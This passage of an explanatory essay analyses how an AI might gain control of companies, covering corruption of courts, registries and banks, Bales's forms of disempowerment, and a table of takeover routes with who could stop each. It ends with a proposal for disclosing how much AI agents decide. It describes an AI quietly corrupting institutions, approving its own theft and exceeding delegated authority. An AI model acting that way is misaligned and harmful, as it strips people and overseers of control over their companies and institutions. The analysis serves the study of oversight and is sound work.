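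All of this assumes that registries, courts and banks keep working. They could fail because of war or corruption, or because they delegated their work to AI. If one AI maintained the share register, advised the judges and screened bank payments, it could approve its own theft.

But if the courts collapsed completely, Northgate's 60% would be worth little. Control of Harrow would go to whoever could guard the gates and pay the crane operators. An AI would gain more by corrupting the institutions quietly, so that they still enforced everyone's contracts but decided the AI's cases in its favour. That would take influence over many separate organisations, each with people who might notice.

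### Would control of companies disempower people?

Bales distinguishes "power-to", the ability to do many things, from "power-over", the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. The usual argument that AIs will seek power is about power-to, such as having money or technology. But one party can gain this kind of power without taking it from anyone else. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich while patients become healthier. The claim that a powerful AI would leave people with less power therefore needs a further argument.

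Bales describes three ways in which people could lose it. The last column applies them to the control of companies.

| Form of disempowerment | Meaning | What control of companies could do |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | An AI has illegitimate power over people | Let it exploit workers who can't easily leave |
| Incapacitation | People can't build good lives | Cut off essentials, if it controlled most of the supply |
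| Disenfranchisement | Humans lose influence over the direction of civilisation | Contribute to this, if governments could no longer restrain the companies |

Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require an extremely powerful AI, and thinks the case for expecting such an AI is speculative. The AI would probably need goals that covered vast scales and long periods, since it could achieve modest goals without taking most of the world's resources. To gain from ruling people, it would also have to be strong enough to overpower them but still need their work or fear their resistance. An AI that only wanted their resources would not have to meet this last condition.

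An AI that controlled ten large companies would still be far from economic control, because governments could tax, regulate or break up those companies. Control of most companies would be more serious, because a government that relied on them for electricity, weapons and tax revenue might be afraid to act.

Even then, people might recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. If owners delegated too much for ten years and then took their companies back, their disempowerment would not count as permanent.

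Bales's argument is less reassuring about delegation, because it deals mainly with AIs that seize power. Bales accepts that many AIs with modest goals might together disempower people without intending to, but leaves that possibility for other work.

### What remains of the takeover model

Each route removes some of the obstacles that slow a hostile bid and leaves others in place.

| Route | What disappears | What remains | Who could stop it |
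|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Disclosure, offer periods, poison pills | The board's legal power to take decisions back | Directors, shareholders, regulators |
| Growth | The target's consent and merger review | The need for money, customers and working assets | Customers, lenders, competitors, competition agencies |
| Crime while institutions work | Most waits before taking control | Opponents' resistance, which comes afterwards | Victims, courts, banks |
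| Crime after institutions fail | Nearly all legal limits | The need for people or machines to run the assets | Anyone able to withhold cooperation or use force |

The takeover model fits delegation worst, because nobody has to make a bid or plan ahead. But early warnings like those in takeover law could still be useful. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that leading AI developers disclose how far their AI agents choose research and approve decisions. They would also list the decisions they reserve for humans, explain how they prevent automatic approval and report any cases where an agent exceeded its authority. Under a similar rule, Harrow's shareholders could learn that an AI was setting the investment plan while the company still employed people who could write another one.
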